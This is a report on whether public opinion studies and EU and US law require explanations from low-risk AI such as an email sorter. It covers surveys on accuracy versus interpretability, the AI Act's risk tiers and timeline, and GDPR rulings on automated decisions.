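For the messages she checks, a list of rules has a clear advantage, because she can see which rules changed. With the network, she can look through the messages that the old and new versions file differently. Reviewing 90 of them would take 45 minutes. She won't know why the network changed, but she will know which messages to watch, and the company can go back to the old version if she doesn't like what she finds.

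## Do the public and the law ask for explanations from low-risk AI?

The public and the law mostly don't require explanations from low-risk AI. People say they value explanations, but less so when little is at stake, and they tend to prefer accuracy when they have to choose. EU and US law requires explanations mainly for decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company can therefore use an opaque network to sort its ordinary mail without explaining the network's decisions, though that may change when one of the messages is a job application.

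### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 people. In the first, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, even if it performed accurately, in each of 20 uses. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between systems that decided by themselves and systems that only made recommendations. In two later samples, which matched the US and UK populations, people rated explanations about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

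Those questions involved no trade-off between explanation and accuracy. In two further studies, participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. They did this for five uses, including allocating vaccines and choosing which standby passengers get a seat, with either low or high stakes. On average they leaned toward accuracy. This preference was stronger at high stakes than at low, even though people also want explanations more when the stakes are high.

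The two findings are compatible, because higher stakes can make both accuracy and explanations more important. Suppose someone rates the importance of accuracy at 3 and explanations at 2 when the stakes are low, and at 5 and 3.5 when they are high. Explanations have become more important, but accuracy's lead has grown from 1 point to 1.5.

The effect of stakes was also very small. When each of 112 people saw every version and could compare them, high stakes shifted the average answer toward accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When each of 1,344 people saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the shift was 0.06. At that size, a random answer from the high-stakes group would favour accuracy more than a random answer from the low-stakes group only about 52% of the time. The averages suggest that people still leaned slightly toward accuracy at low stakes, so a company has little reason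 from these studies to think that users of a low-risk tool would prefer explanations to accuracy.

These results don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The mailroom manager is choosing between 98% and 94% accuracy, while the slider ran down to a system that was "not at all accurate", which nobody could use. Nussberger and colleagues add that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it sound more attractive. In another of their studies, people rated explanations as more than moderately important even for systems that were right 90% of the time.

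### What two citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question before voting. They chose between three systems in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Below human accuracy, full explanation | Human accuracy, partial explanation | Above human accuracy, no explanation |
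|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

None of these scenarios is low-risk, so the percentages don't directly measure what people want from AI that sorts email. They do suggest that the stakes are a poor predictor of whether people want explanations. An error in diagnosing a stroke or in a criminal case can ruin a life, yet the jurors voted in opposite ways on the two.

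The jurors' reasons apply to low-risk AI better than their votes do. Jurors favoured explanations when people could learn from them and improve their prospects, or when explanations would help somebody find and correct a bias. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to write a better application, whereas a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment. One juror cited evidence that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. By this standard, a supplier whose invoice went to the wrong folder needs no explanation, because the supplier has nothing to learn from it and only wants to be paid.

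Thirty-six people are a small sample, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. The Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. The organisers also picked the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not to match real systems.

### Trust and use at low stakes

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) included something close to a low-risk decision. Its 320 participants read about AI systems that helped to plan a customer's meals or to set a prison sentence. They rated interpretable models 2.4 on average for trustworthiness on a four-point scale, and opaque models 2.1. The researchers found no significant evidence that this gap depended on the stakes. However, one participant remarked that getting a taco instead of a pizza for no clear reason isn't nearly as bad as getting an unexplained life sentence.

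Ashoori and Weisz conclude that designers should prefer interpretable models for lower-stakes decisions too. This goes further than their results, because no participant had to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Participants also rated interpretable models as more consistent (2.8 against 2.4), although nothing in the scenarios indicated which kind was more consistent. They may therefore have wanted interpretable models partly because they expected them to be more reliable.

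In the same experiment, telling people how developers had trained and tested a model, and offering them its accuracy figures, raised trustworthiness from 2.0 to 2.4, slightly more than interpretability did. A company can publish test results for an opaque mail sorter even if it can't explain any of the sorter's decisions.

A more recent survey, reported by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, asked directly about everyday uses. It had 150 Americans choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI for 16 tasks. One kind couldn't explain how it reached its results, one accurately explained reasoning that felt foreign, and one accurately explained reasoning like a thoughtful person's. A clear majority wanted the humanlike kind for five tasks, including decisions about bail and military targets. Predicting the weather and scheduling meetings were among the tasks where people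 were least likely to care which kind they got.

Participants also rated how much various qualities affected their trust. A clear explanation mattered 0.80 points more in high-stakes areas than in low-stakes ones (margin of error 0.57 to 1.05), and accuracy mattered 0.65 points more (0.44 to 0.85). Because these ranges overlap, it remains unclear whether low stakes make people care relatively more about accuracy or about explanations. If the figures are exact, explanations lose more importance than accuracy as the stakes fall, the opposite of what the slider studies found.

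All these studies measured what people say, and people may act differently. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who thought an AI joke recommender was opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew it was more accurate than humans. Choosing a joke carries very little risk, so opacity may drive some users away from even a harmless product. People do use spam filters every day without knowing how they work, but this may be because hardly anyone offers them a readable filter that works as well. In the experiments on human review, many people barely looked at the explanations they received. The company could find out what its own staff want by putting a "Why is this here?" button next to each message and counting how often they press it.

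In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), 20 finance professionals treated accuracy and legal compliance as requirements that transparency couldn't replace, though they were more willing to adopt tools they found easy to understand. Finance is mostly a high-stakes field, but any company has to put compliance first, so it needs to know when the law requires an explanation.

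### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, most systems pose limited or no risk. The Act bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as safety-related AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

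The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, lists transparency, documentation and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. Providers will have to make these systems suitably accurate and robust, transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and designed so that people can oversee them. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations that use such systems face specific requirements on staff competence and training. The Act doesn't ban opaque models even in high-risk systems, and it doesn't set a rule for trading accuracy against transparency.

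These duties don't apply yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

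The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Those answers are much less than an account of how the model works, and a company could often provide them for an opaque system.

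According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. But those sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so somebody who asked for an explanation today might find that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

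The law places far fewer duties on organisations whose AI systems are low-risk, and none requires them to explain an output. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to disclose them. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, though older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a company counts as a provider if it puts its own brand on a chatbot. Organisations must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but Mondaq explains that the law no longer requires any particular level of understanding.

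The Act requires almost nothing of the mailroom as long as its network only moves messages. If the company adds a chatbot that answers customers, it must make sure they know they are talking to software. Someone who uses AI to tag their own holiday photos has no duties as a user, because the Act exempts purely personal use.

The forty rules may not fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that not every automated system legally counts as AI, and rules that a person wrote by hand probably don't. Being exempt could be a real advantage for a readable system in recruitment, but it makes very little difference in a mailroom, where the company would have few duties under the Act even if it used the network.

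### Decisions about people

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company allowed to make such decisions generally has to let people contest them and ask for a human to step in. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". As van der Veer and colleagues point out, the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

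In 2025, the EU Court of Justice gave the binding text more force in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company that assessed her credit claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh its interests against hers.

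This ruling doesn't clearly favour readable models. A formula that an engineer can read may be useless to a customer, and a company can find out how different data would change the result by rerunning the system, even if it is opaque. However, the explanation has to describe what actually happened, so a post hoc explanation that only approximates the system might not meet the requirement.

The case also matters for low-risk systems because the refused contract was worth only €10 a month, and the rules on automated decisions still applied. A company therefore can't assume that a decision is insignificant under the GDPR just because little of the company's money is at stake.

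US credit law is similar. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse somebody a loan, even when the loan is small or the model is opaque. The mailroom's owner has no such duty when it uses AI to sort customers' emails, but if it started using AI to decide which customers could pay in instalments, it would need a system whose reasons it could state correctly.

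*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that people must always be able to get a meaningful explanation of AI decisions that affect them individually, and its concerns include basic online interactions. This is a good principle for decisions about housing or insurance, but when AI misfiles an email, the user only needs to move it.

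### Official guidance

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework treats reliability as a necessary basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. It accepts that not every quality matters equally in every setting, but it offers no formula for trading accuracy against interpretability. The choice depends on the context and the values involved, and organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it. A company that sorts mail with a neural network would need only a few lines to explain how it tested the network and why nobody needs to follow the network's reasoning.

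Leslie's guidance for the British public sector is more specific. It allows light oversight for low-stakes systems that aren't safety-critical, don't directly affect people's lives and don't process potentially sensitive social or demographic data. Software that reads addresses on envelopes comes close to meeting all three conditions. An email sorter may fail the last one, because people write to companies about illnesses, debts and divorces. The company then has to think about who can see the data as well as about misfiled messages, and making the model interpretable wouldn't solve the privacy problem.

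### When the legal category misleads

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is close to the expected harm from an error. But the Act's duties depend mainly on lists of uses and on what the provider intends a system to do, so a system's legal risk category can be higher or lower than its real risk.

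A school's vocabulary app that assesses pupils and picks their next exercise may count as high-risk, because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that evaluate learning. A bad pick wastes a minute of a pupil's time. Spam filters aren't on the list, though one that deletes a court order may cost a law firm a million dollars.

Job applications show how the laws can treat the same error differently. Suppose the network files an application as junk and nobody reads it. The network is meant to sort mail, not to recruit, so it probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Even a sorter built for a recruitment department might not count as high-risk. activeMind.legal lists exemptions for systems in Annex III areas, including one for narrow procedural tasks, and Freshfields reports that draft EU guidelines give sorting documents into predefined categories as an example. The provider would have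 to document why it thought the exemption applied.

Under the GDPR, the applicant could argue that software alone had rejected her, and that losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The company could reply that it had made no decision about her and had only lost her email. It isn't clear who would win, but the company can avoid the argument by having a person check the junk folder for applications.
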